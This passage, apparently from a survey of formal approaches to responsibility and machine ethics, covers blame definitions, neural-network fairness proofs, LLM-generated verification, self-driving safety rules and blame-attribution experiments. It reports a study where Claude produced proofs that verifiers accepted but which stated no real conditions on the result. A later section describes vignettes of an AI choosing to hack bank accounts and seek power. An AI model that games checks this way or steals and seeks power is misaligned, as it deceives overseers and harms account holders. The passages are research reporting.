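So far the observer has seen everything. If Ben doesn't know what Ann decided, then from his point of view failure becomes certain only when he rejects, so he is responsible, but he isn't if he knows that she has already rejected. The observer's knowledge has a partly similar role to an agent's beliefs in Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, except that here an agent is either responsible or not. If Ben thought Ann equally likely to approve or reject, his degree of blame for rejecting would be 0.75, the average of 1 (if she approved) and 1/2 (if she rejected).

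*On the Role of Cognizance in Responsibility* (Canaia and Dalla Preda, 2024) compares an observer who sees everything with four who see less. It uses a version of the same program that records each administrator's decision on a separate line of code.

| Hidden from the observer | Responsible when access fails | Responsible when access succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ann if she rejects, otherwise Ben | Ben |
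| Ann's decision and the record of it | Ben if he rejects | Nobody |
| Ann's decision only | The line that records Ann's rejection, otherwise Ben | Ben |
| Ben's decision and the record of it | Ann if she rejects | Nobody |
| Ben's decision only | Ann if she rejects, otherwise the line that records Ben's rejection | The line that records Ben's approval |

Canaia and Dalla Preda prove that a better-informed observer can predict at least as much about the outcome and never has to withdraw a prediction. Partial knowledge therefore works like a sound abstraction for predictions, but not for verdicts about responsibility, where learning more can replace the suspect rather than shorten a list of suspects. When both administrators reject, someone who sees only Ben's decision holds Ben responsible. If they then learn that Ann also rejected, they have to clear Ben and hold Ann responsible instead.

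The rows that name a line of code are also odd because that line had no freedom. Canaia and Dalla Preda describe it as a free choice relative to the observer, who can't see the decision and first learns of it from the record. This helps someone trace a fault, because it shows where the evidence first appears. But it is a poor account of responsibility, for which we want to know who acted, not when the observer found out.

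They also identify details that an investigator can safely ignore. In their version, the administrators enter whole numbers from −1 to 2, and positive numbers mean approval. An observer who sees only whether each number is positive reaches the same verdicts as one who sees the numbers. In general, the verdicts stay the same if the observer confuses only traces that guarantee the same behaviour. Definitions of blame usually lack such an exact condition, though we can check this one only after somebody has listed the behaviours that matter.

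Listing every trace is possible for a program with only eight. Deng and Cousot (2021) explain in *The Systematic Design of Responsibility Analysis by Abstract Interpretation* that no algorithm can carry out the exact analysis for programs in general. Their longer article gives a sound approximation that groups executions into paths and lists the actions that may be responsible on each. The list can include extra actions, but it never omits one that the exact definition would pick out. They provide no automatic analyser and illustrate the method on small programs. The guarantee applies only to their definition, so an analyser could clear Ben correctly under that definition in a case where most people would blame him.

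### Proving that an attribute makes no difference

Fairness proofs have got further in practice. Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues published an early tool, FairSquare, in 2017. It expresses fairness as a property of a program that involves chance, so a claim about groups of applicants becomes a claim about probabilities. According to *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019), nobody had shown it to work on neural networks with more than three inputs and two hidden nodes, the simple units between a network's inputs and its output.

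Urban and colleagues wanted to handle larger networks, and chose a condition that involves no probabilities. Someone picks a sensitive input, such as age. The network *N* is fair if, for any two people *x* and *x*′ who differ only in that input,

*N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*′).

Testing can find violations of this condition, but it can't rule them out, because there are too many possible people to test. A proof has to cover all of these people at once. This is hard because each hidden node can be active or inactive, and the network follows a different formula for each combination. Four nodes have 16 combinations, and 20 nodes have over a million.

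But many combinations never occur, so the tool divides the possible inputs into boxes and checks which nodes can change state within each box. If every input in a box leads to the same decision, the box is fair and needs no further analysis. If only a few nodes are undecided, a slower analysis works backwards from each decision to the inputs that produce it. Otherwise the tool halves the box and tries again. Once the boxes reach a minimum size, it sets aside any that remain unresolved.

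The backward step is easiest to follow with a lender that refuses people over 60 who ask for more than 10,000 and approves everyone else. The step traces each decision back to the applications that lead to it. With age removed from those applications, refusals cover amounts above 10,000 and approvals cover every amount. The two overlap above 10,000, so people who differ only in age can get different answers there. At or below 10,000 there is no overlap, so the lender is provably fair with respect to age for those amounts.

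### What the proofs covered, and how long they took

Urban and colleagues first checked whether the tool could detect bias that they had planted. They took a German credit dataset and gave bad scores to randomly chosen people aged 60 or over who had asked for more than €1,000. They trained eight networks on the biased data and eight on a clean version. Each network had 17 inputs and 20 hidden nodes, and they analysed all possible inputs. For loans above €1,000, age could change the decision in a median of 23.4 per cent of the input space for networks trained on the biased data, against about 6.7 per cent for those trained on the clean data. With the fastest of three methods, the median analysis took 16 minutes for the biased data and 5 minutes for the clean data, and the slowest took almost seven hours.

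They also used the data behind COMPAS, the reoffending score, and asked narrower questions, such as whether race affected the result for people under 25. Race could affect the result in a median of 0.99 per cent of the input space after they had planted racial bias, and in about 0.3 per cent without it. The slowest run on these data took nearly 71 hours.

To see how the method scales, they trained networks of different sizes on census data to predict people's incomes. The table shows the share of inputs the analysis completed, using the method that generally did best here. The narrow group is white, single, blue-collar workers in private employment, aged 53 or under.

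| Hidden nodes | All inputs | Time | Narrow group | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 1 h 29 min | 100% | 3 min |
| 80 | 61.4% | 10 h 25 min | 99.96% | 3 min |
| 320 | 24.3% | 9 h 42 min | 99.94% | 4 min |
| 1,280 | none | over 13 h | 99.95% | 25 min |

"Completed" means that the tool reached an answer for that part of the input space, which may be that the network is biased there. For the network with 320 nodes, the tool found no bias in the quarter of the input space that it covered, and it reported the rest as unknown. These are small networks, but Urban and colleagues found that larger ones were no more accurate on their data, so the limit on size may matter less than it seems for a lender with a table of 20 facts about each applicant.

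The percentages are shares of the space of possible inputs, not of applicants. Loans of up to €1,000 take up 4 per cent of the input space in the German data, however many customers ask for them. A biased region of 1 per cent could contain half of a bank's applicants or none. The tool can weight the results by how common each kind of applicant is, but someone has to supply those figures.

### What the proof takes from the specification

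A proof establishes that a particular network satisfies a particular condition for every input in a stated region, which is far more than any test can show. The condition's connection to fairness comes entirely from the person who wrote it.

The choice of sensitive input is the clearest example. Urban and colleagues also asked whether the number of previous offences affected the risk score of white defendants, and the tool reported "bias" in a median of about 3 per cent of the input space for the clean data. They call this bias intended, since one would expect people with more offences to be at higher risk. The calculation is the same as for race, so it doesn't distinguish a difference that wrongs somebody from one the score is meant to reflect. Urban and colleagues say they don't try to settle this.

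The condition also changes one input and holds the others fixed. To make their clean data, Urban and colleagues took the largest racial group, copied every record and altered only the entry for race. If that group consisted of five hundred white people, the clean data would also contain five hundred Asian and five hundred Hispanic people whose records are otherwise identical. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this operation because belonging to a racial group partly consists of the things that the copies hold fixed.

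Even if one accepts the operation, the condition rules out little. The college admits everyone with a test mark of 70, and one group's marks are ten points lower. The mark is the only input, so changing an applicant's race changes nothing, and the college passes despite admitting the two groups at very different rates. The condition therefore doesn't imply equal selection rates, although Urban and colleagues call it stronger because it protects every pair of people who differ only in the sensitive input, and it is stricter about such pairs.

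Urban and colleagues recognise that other inputs can act as proxies for race, and suggest treating postcode as the sensitive input where it is one. A mortgage lender might then fail the test for using postcodes to estimate flood risk. No analysis of the network can show whether postcode is a proxy for race or for flood risk, because that depends on facts about the town.

### When proofs become cheap

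Until recently, most software went unverified because writing proofs took too much work. In December 2025, *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) forecast that AI would change this. Language models make mistakes, but a small, trusted program can check a finished proof and reject it if any step is invalid.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) supports his claim. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them all, which would be impossible, because a proof checker called Rocq checked them.

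People have to read the specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the specification came from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many unusual inputs to look for failures. Claude proved that 239 such tests would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks. The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and they don't show that the libraries have no other bugs.

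The libraries' developers had already written the tests, and hardly anyone thinks a crash is the right result. Fairness has no comparable set of agreed tests. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying the system and choosing the right abstractions and assumptions. This bottleneck arises even for software with no moral content.

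Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined whether verified programs also had useful specifications. They had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 programming exercises ten times each in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, following a method from earlier research. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those stated no condition on the result for it to prove, so the acceptance rate does not measure how many programs were correct. Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a condition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. This low figure partly reflects the method, whose example prompt contains test cases but no such condition. Vempaty and colleagues also warn that a condition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition.

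A specification can also include a condition that is too weak. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets this specification. In a second system, which forced every program to refer to a separate specification, 11.5 per cent of the verified programs on one set of exercises and 14.8 per cent on another failed tests that the system had not been given.

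Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness has a similar weakness, since a college that rejects everyone satisfies it. Anyone can see that 0 is not the largest number in the list, and a hidden test can record the right answer, but a hidden test for fairness would need cases whose right answer people already agree on.

Some moral conditions are also awkward to state in the usual tools. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that we can't verify a property until we have one. TLA+, a language for describing systems, treats each run as a sequence of states, which suits a rule such as "at most one traffic light is ever green". Responsibility doesn't fit this pattern, because we can't tell that Ann settled the outcome without considering runs in which she approved. Urban and colleagues' condition compares two runs, so we can state it by describing two copies of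 the program side by side. A claim that selection rates are equal is about a whole population, and stating it requires probabilities as well.

Quick proofs still help with the harder part. Tolmach and Klaus observe that writing a formal description forces people to make their assumptions explicit, and a bank that can check a definition in an afternoon can try several and study where each one fails. It can also stop at the first definition its network satisfies. A network that fails when postcode is the sensitive input may well pass when race is, and the proof checker will accept that certificate regardless of why the bank chose that definition.

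## Duties built into vehicles and robots

Drivers owe other people on the road reasonable care, and after a crash a court decides whether they took it. The maker of an automated car must define reasonable care beforehand, in quantities the car's sensors can measure. Any proof that the car meets this definition also depends on assumptions about tyres, ice and other people's driving, which can't be verified by analysing the code.

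### Keeping a safe distance

A well-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It aims for a car that never causes a crash, because no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. The designers of RSS also wanted an alternative to counting accidents. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, so to show that a car was a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and start again after every software change.

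"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" turns the duty of care in tort law into five rules. The first three forbid a car to hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. The fourth requires it to be careful where visibility is limited, and the fifth requires it to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a distance. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. In the worst case, the car behind speeds up for the whole of its response time and then brakes as gently as the model allows. To avoid a collision, the gap between them must be at least

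*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + ρ*a*)²/(2*b*) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. The rear car must brake at a rate of at least *b*, and the front car at no more than *B*.

If one car follows another at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, it covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s before it brakes. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is about 43 metres. If we assume that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the gap falls to about 24 metres.

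When the gap is too small, RSS counts the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response" from both cars. After its response time, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *B*. A car that breaks these rules is responsible for any crash that follows. RSS does not assign degrees of responsibility, unlike the formal definitions of blameworthiness.

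Setting *b* means deciding how hard a reasonable driver should brake. Suppose a driver is following 30 metres behind another car when it brakes at 8 m/s². She reacts in half a second, brakes at 4 m/s² and hits it at about 6 m/s. If the regulator has set *b* to 4 m/s², she was following too closely and was breaking the rules before anyone braked. If *b* is 6 m/s², her distance was fine and she was at fault for braking too gently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulation should fix these parameters and allow different values for robotic cars and for wet or icy roads.

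The limit on the front car's braking has an odder consequence. Suppose a child runs into a fast road, and the driver in front brakes at 9 m/s² to miss her. The car behind is at exactly the permitted distance, happens to be speeding up, and hits his car. Under the rules, the front driver is responsible because he braked harder than 8 m/s². A regulator can make such cases rarer by raising this limit, *B*, but then everyone must keep a larger gap. If *B* were unlimited, every driver would have to treat the car in front as if it were stationary, and the required gap would grow from 24 metres to 49.

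### What the proof establishes

A proof by induction shows that a car following these rules never hits the car in front. The car starts in a safe situation, and no crash can happen until the situation becomes dangerous. Whenever it does, the proper response leads either to a safe gap or to a stop without a collision, so the next stretch of driving also starts safely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and prove that there would be no collisions if everyone complied. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the single-lane part in a theorem prover and extends its guarantee to runnable code.

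The need for a proof also affected which duties were included. A car calculates how hard it must brake for each neighbouring car separately, then follows the strictest requirement. This works only if the requirements never conflict. If the rules had also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car in the middle of a queue might have had to accelerate and brake at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore left that duty out, although a considerate driver with a clear road ahead might well speed up.

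The rules can also leave nobody responsible for a crash. Suppose a car is stationary on a motorway. A second car swerves around it at the last moment, and a third, which was following the second at a proper distance, crashes into the stationary car. The third driver was entitled to assume that the second was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The second driver had not kept a safe distance, but hit nobody. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether anyone can blame the second driver. Delays make blame even harder to assign because it may start at a different moment for each of the two cars in a crash, as *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out.

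### Ice, lorries and unknown brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the distance formula compares only where the cars stop, so it misses collisions that happen before the cars reach those positions. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the project and employed Weast.

For example, a car with good brakes is travelling at 30 m/s behind a lorry doing 20 m/s. The lorry brakes at 4 m/s² and the car, half a second later, at 10 m/s². If the car doesn't speed up before braking, it stops in 60 metres and the lorry in 50, so the formula requires a gap of only 10 metres. But the car gains 17.5 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so with a gap of 12 metres it would hit the lorry. The original proof is still valid, because it assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Koopman and colleagues added a term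 for cases where the rear car brakes harder.

They worried more about the numbers that go into the formula. A car cannot determine how well the one in front can brake, which depends on tyre pressure, any new brakes the owner has fitted and the strength of the driver's leg. Its own brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances from 1.4 metres, for a car with strong brakes behind one with weak brakes, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. Nobody would want to ride in a car that always kept the longest distance, even though it would be safe.

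One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and prove safety within each. The car then uses probabilities to judge which region it is in. This makes clear which part of the safety case is proof and which is estimate, but it doesn't improve the estimate. A car that mistakes ice for wet tarmac will keep a distance proven safe for wet tarmac, which may be too short on ice.

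Engineers can settle most of these disputes by experiment. They agree on a concrete level, measured in metres and seconds, so when someone finds a collision that the formula misses, they can add a term, much as chip designers added timing to their contracts after Spectre. They can also measure how hard a driver is able to brake, but that doesn't settle *b*, which depends on how hard other people are entitled to expect her to brake.

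*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS as obligations and permissions, describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as "fundamentally *social*" because it depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also rely on social acceptance. They chose not to require drivers to allow for a stationary car hidden in front of the one they are following, because that would take a gap of about 45 metres at 30 m/s and ordinary drivers keep much less. If most drivers follow too closely, a model fitted to common practice will classify doing so as reasonable care.

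IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving has to consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It does not specify values for these assumptions.

### An aircraft with a ranking of harms

Many duties have no units at all. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, built a program that chooses among plans by ranking the principles each would violate. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe its use in an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The policy has four principles, most important first:

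1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft.
4. Do not damage property.

The aircraft may be able to land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with overhead power lines or in a field with people in it. The first plan violates nothing, the next two risk property, and the last risks people. The program prefers plans with the fewest and least serious violations. The researchers used a model checker, a tool that works through every possible execution of a program, to try every combination of available plans. It confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

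The general theorem is that the program always picks the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". It still holds if the aircraft lands on someone its camera missed in long grass. The theorem also takes the ranking as given, and the researchers supplied it. They ranked the aircraft above property, so it would land on a greenhouse if that were the only way to save itself, though the greenhouse's owner might prefer a different ranking. The example also doesn't distinguish a field with one person in it from a field with two hundred.

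*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) did similar work on ground robots. It verified the choices of a robot with a "consequence engine", which predicts the outcome of each action. A later robot could move into the path of a person walking towards danger. It ranked its options by Isaac Asimov's three laws, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order. The researchers gave the program every possible ranking of two or three options under each law. They proved that whenever it picked an option that broke the third law, every other option broke the first or second. Dennis and Fisher state that this verified the robot's reasoning, not the preferences it started from.

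The more recent *Formal Raising* (2026) keeps this division of labour. It applies ethical checks throughout an AI system's development and resolves conflicts between principles using a priority order that somebody configures.

### The house that would not evacuate

Having the people affected approve the rules would probably have failed as a safeguard in a case Dennis and Fisher describe. They were using the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with good and bad effects only if the act isn't wrong in itself, the bad effect is neither intended nor the means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad.

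Their program controlled a smart home. When a fire breaks out at night, the house can switch on the lights, start an evacuation, or do both. Having the lights on scores −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe scores +10. The researchers expected the house to do both, but the rules forbade it. Having the lights on counts as bad because of its negative score, and it lets people see, leave and be safe, so it is a bad means to a good end. The program also listed having the lights on as the intended result of pressing the switch, which breaks the rule against intending something bad.

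Dennis and Fisher report that the researchers could not agree on a solution, but the two now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate result of the lights being on. The −1 then belongs to a side effect, and the house is allowed to evacuate. The fire, the people and the electricity bill are unchanged; only the variable that is assigned the −1 is different. The loop version of the trolley problem was just as sensitive to how the modeller divided up the events.

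This weakens one of the main arguments for writing ethics as logical rules. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, favour such rules because people can easily understand them. Each rule in the smart home was easy to understand, but the people who wrote them still missed what the rules implied together. Dennis and Fisher recommend also testing a system on situations where the right answer is known, such as a house fire. This is sensible, but it works best for questions that hardly need a moral theory.

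### The trolley problem as a program

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, applied the same doctrine to two trolley cases. In the ordinary case, the agent can switch the train to the side track. In the other, the agent can push an onlooker off a bridge so that the collision stops the train. Most people accept switching and reject pushing. Earlier programs got this result by having the programmer label each killing as intentional or unintentional. Berreby and colleagues wanted their program to determine whether a killing was intentional from a description of the world that contained no moral terms.

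Their description specifies what each event requires and what it brings about, and the program traces the resulting chains of events. If the agent pushes the onlooker, the train hits him and leaves the track, so it never reaches the five. One bad event has prevented another, so the program treats the first as a means and forbids the push. The switch diverts the train from the main track before anyone dies. The person on the side track dies later, and that death does not help save the five, so the program permits the switch. If five people are on the side track and one is on the main track, the program forbids the switch too.

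This improves on labels, because the same rules apply to any new arrangement of tracks. But Berreby and colleagues still had to make moral choices. They count an event as bad if it violates a right, weigh events by the number of people involved, and treat pushing, unlike lying or stealing, as harmless in itself. They also equate using an event as a means with intending it, so the program can't represent someone who relies on a bad event without intending it.

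In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) put these choices in modules that a user can swap. One module defines what is good, and another defines which acts are right given that definition. They tested the system on a case in which a doctor has to choose among three treatments for 100 patients. Under the third, 30 of the cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

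| Treatment | Cured | Die | Unchanged | Score by helpfulness | Score by right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The first score is the number cured minus the number who die. The second counts any outcome that affects people without violating their rights as good, so patients who stay ill count in a treatment's favour. A utilitarian module, which permits only the best total, selects Gamma on the first score and Alpha on the second. Under the doctrine of double effect, Gamma is impermissible on both scores because it uses deaths as a means, but Alpha is impermissible only on the first. The utilitarian module's choice therefore depends on a few lines of code that define what counts as good, and the doctor could not work out which definition to use from any theorem about the rest of the program.

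Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, find that researchers in logic-based ethics formalise principles for choosing the right act and commonly treat the theory of the good as a parameter. The paper instead defines values explicitly. In one example, an agent supports generosity by giving to anyone it believes to be poor. Under this definition, a company that gave money to poor people purely for publicity would also count as supporting generosity.

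### Harm as crossing a boundary

RSS requires cars to be able to stay at least 50 centimetres away from a pedestrian standing in a residential street, assuming that she won't accelerate at more than 2 m/s² and will stop in an emergency. Some researchers hope to base a much more general account of harm on this idea of a boundary that others must not cross.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the idea in *«Boundaries»*, a series of essays he began in 2022. He starts with things that separate an inside from an outside, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's border. His formal version divides the world into an interior, its actions, its perceptions and the environment. A boundary is intact if the environment affects the interior only through perceptions, and the interior affects the environment only through actions. To measure a breach, we ask whether knowing the environment's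 state would help us predict the interior's next state when we already know the interior's present state, actions and perceptions. For example, knowing that a knife is about to stab someone would help us predict the next state of their body.

David Dalrymple, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI, proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerning duties). He conjectures that some set of constraints, simple enough for people to understand, would make a catastrophe very unlikely if a powerful AI system obeyed them. If he is right, nobody would have to formalise everything that people value. His leading candidates for these constraints are rules against crossing boundaries.

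A prohibition on crossing a person's boundary is attractive because it needs much less moral detail than a full theory of the good. But the definition needs some account of consent, because a surgeon and a mugger both cut through skin. It also needs a threshold, which somebody has to choose, because exhaust fumes enter everyone's lungs. The definition misses some harms. It permits lies because they enter through perception, so a fraudster can take a pensioner's savings without touching her. A lifeguard who lets somebody drown crosses no boundary either.

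Dalrymple can reply that he aims to prevent catastrophes, not every kind of wrong, and that mass killing would certainly breach the victims' boundaries. A defender might also treat consent as a boundary that somebody opens from the inside. That answers part of the objection, but an AI system could do enormous damage through persuasion alone. The system would also need a model of the world good enough to predict which of its actions would breach somebody's boundary. Both proposals are still research programmes and don't yet give engineers a formula to apply to a particular robot. RSS does, but Koopman and colleagues found a gap in its formula even for two vehicles in a single lane.

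## Experiments: do the definitions match people's judgements?

Koopman and colleagues could find a gap in the formula for safe driving distances because everyone agrees on what a collision is. No instrument detects blame or unfairness, so researchers usually test definitions of them by asking people. They describe a short case, collect ratings or choices, and compare these with the results the definition gives.

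### Teams that lose

Psychologists have run a series of tests comparing people's judgements with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1 for a decisive act and falls with each further change needed to make the act decisive. In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) put each participant in a team with three computer players. Every player had very little time to estimate the number of triangles in a complicated figure. In one version the team won if at least one player was exactly right, and in another only if every player was within two of the right number. Participants then rated each player's responsibility for the result. The formula predicted their ratings better than a simple test of whether the player's answer had made a difference. But participants also blamed a player who was off by four more than one who was off by three, although both were outside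 the limit.

The formula's success had another possible explanation. Every player had the same task, so people might have divided a fixed amount of blame among those who failed. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) separated the two explanations with a team of four cooks, two making starters, one the main course and one the dessert. The team wins if the main course, the dessert and at least one starter are good. The table shows how much blame 83 students in Jerusalem gave the first starter cook, whose dish always failed.

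| What happened | Chockler–Halpern degree | Equal division of blame | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four dishes failed | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.55 |
| Only the other starter was good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4.46 |
| Only the main course was good | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5.43 |

The cook got less blame when the other starter was good, as the formula implies. If people had divided blame equally, the last two ratings would have been the same, and both would have been higher than the first. The formula also implies more blame when the main course was good, but the rating hardly changed. In a repeat with 61 London students and a computer game, blame rose only when the player became fully decisive.

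The students also blamed the main-course and dessert cooks more than the starter cooks when everyone failed, although the formula gives all four cooks 1/3. Zultan and colleagues' explanation is that a main-course cook can become decisive in more ways, since the dessert and either starter would have to succeed. Their revised formula replaces the number of changes, *k*, with

1/(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + …),

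where each *n* is the number of changes along one route. The starter cook has one route of two changes, so *k* is still 2 and the degree is 1/3. The main-course cook has two such routes, so *k* is 1 and the degree is 1/2. In a third experiment, 40 Americans judged a new team whose members should have had degrees of 0.6, 0.5, 1/3 and 1/3 when everyone failed. Their average blame, out of 20, was 19.3, 15.4, 13.0 and 13.4.

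### How much a member mattered beforehand

Cases with bystanders are a worse problem. If one person watches an attack that she could have stopped, her degree of responsibility for it is 1. If five people watch and any one of them could have stopped it, each of them still has degree 1. Yet people feel less responsible when others could also have helped. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, proposed that people also consider how critical someone is before anything happens. Under their rule, a team member who is indispensable has a criticality of 1, while members who can replace one another share it equally, so each of the five bystanders has a criticality of 1/5.

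They tested this on 40 people recruited online, who rated one player, A, in a range of team tasks. Before seeing the results, participants rated how critical A was, and their average ratings followed the rule closely (correlation 0.97). Participants then saw the results and rated A's responsibility from 0 to 100. In four cases with the same criticality, the average ratings were 48 where A's degree was 1/3, 58 where it was 1/2, and 82 and 90 where it was 1. In two cases where A's degree was 1/2 but his criticality differed, the ratings were 25 and 66.

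The revised model adds a constant to a weighted average of criticality and degree of responsibility.

| Model | Correlation with ratings | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality alone | 0.67 | 22.4 |
| Degree of responsibility alone | 0.77 | 19.6 |
| Criticality and whether A was decisive (yes or no) | 0.89 | 13.9 |
| Criticality and degree of responsibility | 0.90 | 10.8 |

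Adding criticality raised the share of variation the model explained from 59 to 81 per cent. Some improvement was to be expected, because Lagnado and colleagues could adjust the constant and the weight. But no such adjustment could make the original formula fit one result. When everybody failed, participants held A more responsible if the team had needed all its members to succeed than if it had needed only one. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives A more responsibility in the second case, because only then was A decisive.

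The third row of the table gives weaker support for the formula. Once the model includes criticality, a yes-or-no test does almost as well overall as counting changes. Lagnado and colleagues still prefer the count because a yes-or-no test assigns no responsibility to players who weren't decisive, whereas participants assigned them some.

Later work narrowed down what "critical" means. Suppose two teammates each have an even chance of succeeding. The first is decisive with probability one half whether the team needs both of them to succeed or only one, yet people consider her more critical when it needs both. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, found that people seem to consider only the successes in which a member would be decisive, and to ignore the failures. She is decisive in every success when the team needs both players, but in only one of the three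 ways to succeed when it needs one. Chockler and Halpern's formula, by contrast, treats good and bad outcomes alike.

People also care about order and skill. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) found in *When contributions make a difference* that when team members act in turn, the last one gets less blame or credit if the result was already settled. Deng and Cousot's analysis of programs, which looks for the event that first settles the outcome, would give that last member none. In a study of darts teams, *Blame the Skilled*, Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado (2011) found that ratings depended on both a player's skill and how well the player had thrown. A modeller can add variables for order and skill, but these experiments don't show how many more would be needed.

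### When one of the agents is a machine

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story where a person and an AI system both contribute to a theft from bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each agent caused the loss, how much each was to blame, and how likely the loss would have been without that agent. The first study had 50 participants and the other four had about 160 each. The table shows average blame in five versions of the story.

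| Who chose the goal | Who chose to hack | Who did the hacking | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Human | AI | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI | AI | AI | 49 | 73 |
| AI | AI | Human | 87 | 57 |
| AI | Human | Human | 94 | 26 |

In the first version, a case of misuse, participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without the user or without the AI. So they thought both had made about the same difference, and a structural-equation model with one variable for each would give both a degree of 1. They still blamed the user almost twice as much as the AI. In the second and third versions, where the AI was misaligned, they blamed the AI more. It made no significant difference whether the AI had only picked a criminal method or had also started seeking power for itself.

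Participants mostly put more blame on whoever chose the crime, but in the fourth version they blamed the human more even though the human only carried out the AI's instructions. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought a human could refuse and an AI tool could not. That would also explain why a human who decided to hack got 94 and an AI that decided the same got 74. A causal model with the same variables and equations for both cannot produce that difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness could, given figures for what the AI believed and what it would have lost by refusing.

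The researchers then added a developer who had either skipped the security tests or ignored their results. This lowered the ratings for the user but left those for the AI largely unchanged. They also described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose to hack, this reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. The new description gave more detail about the machine's work, which may have drawn attention to it. Still, Chockler and Halpern's formula is sensitive to description too, since adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle changed Billy's degree of responsibility. If people's judgements also change with the description, they are an unreliable standard for choosing between models.

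People do not consistently blame machines more than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed the machine more in driving, less in farming, and about the same in health care.

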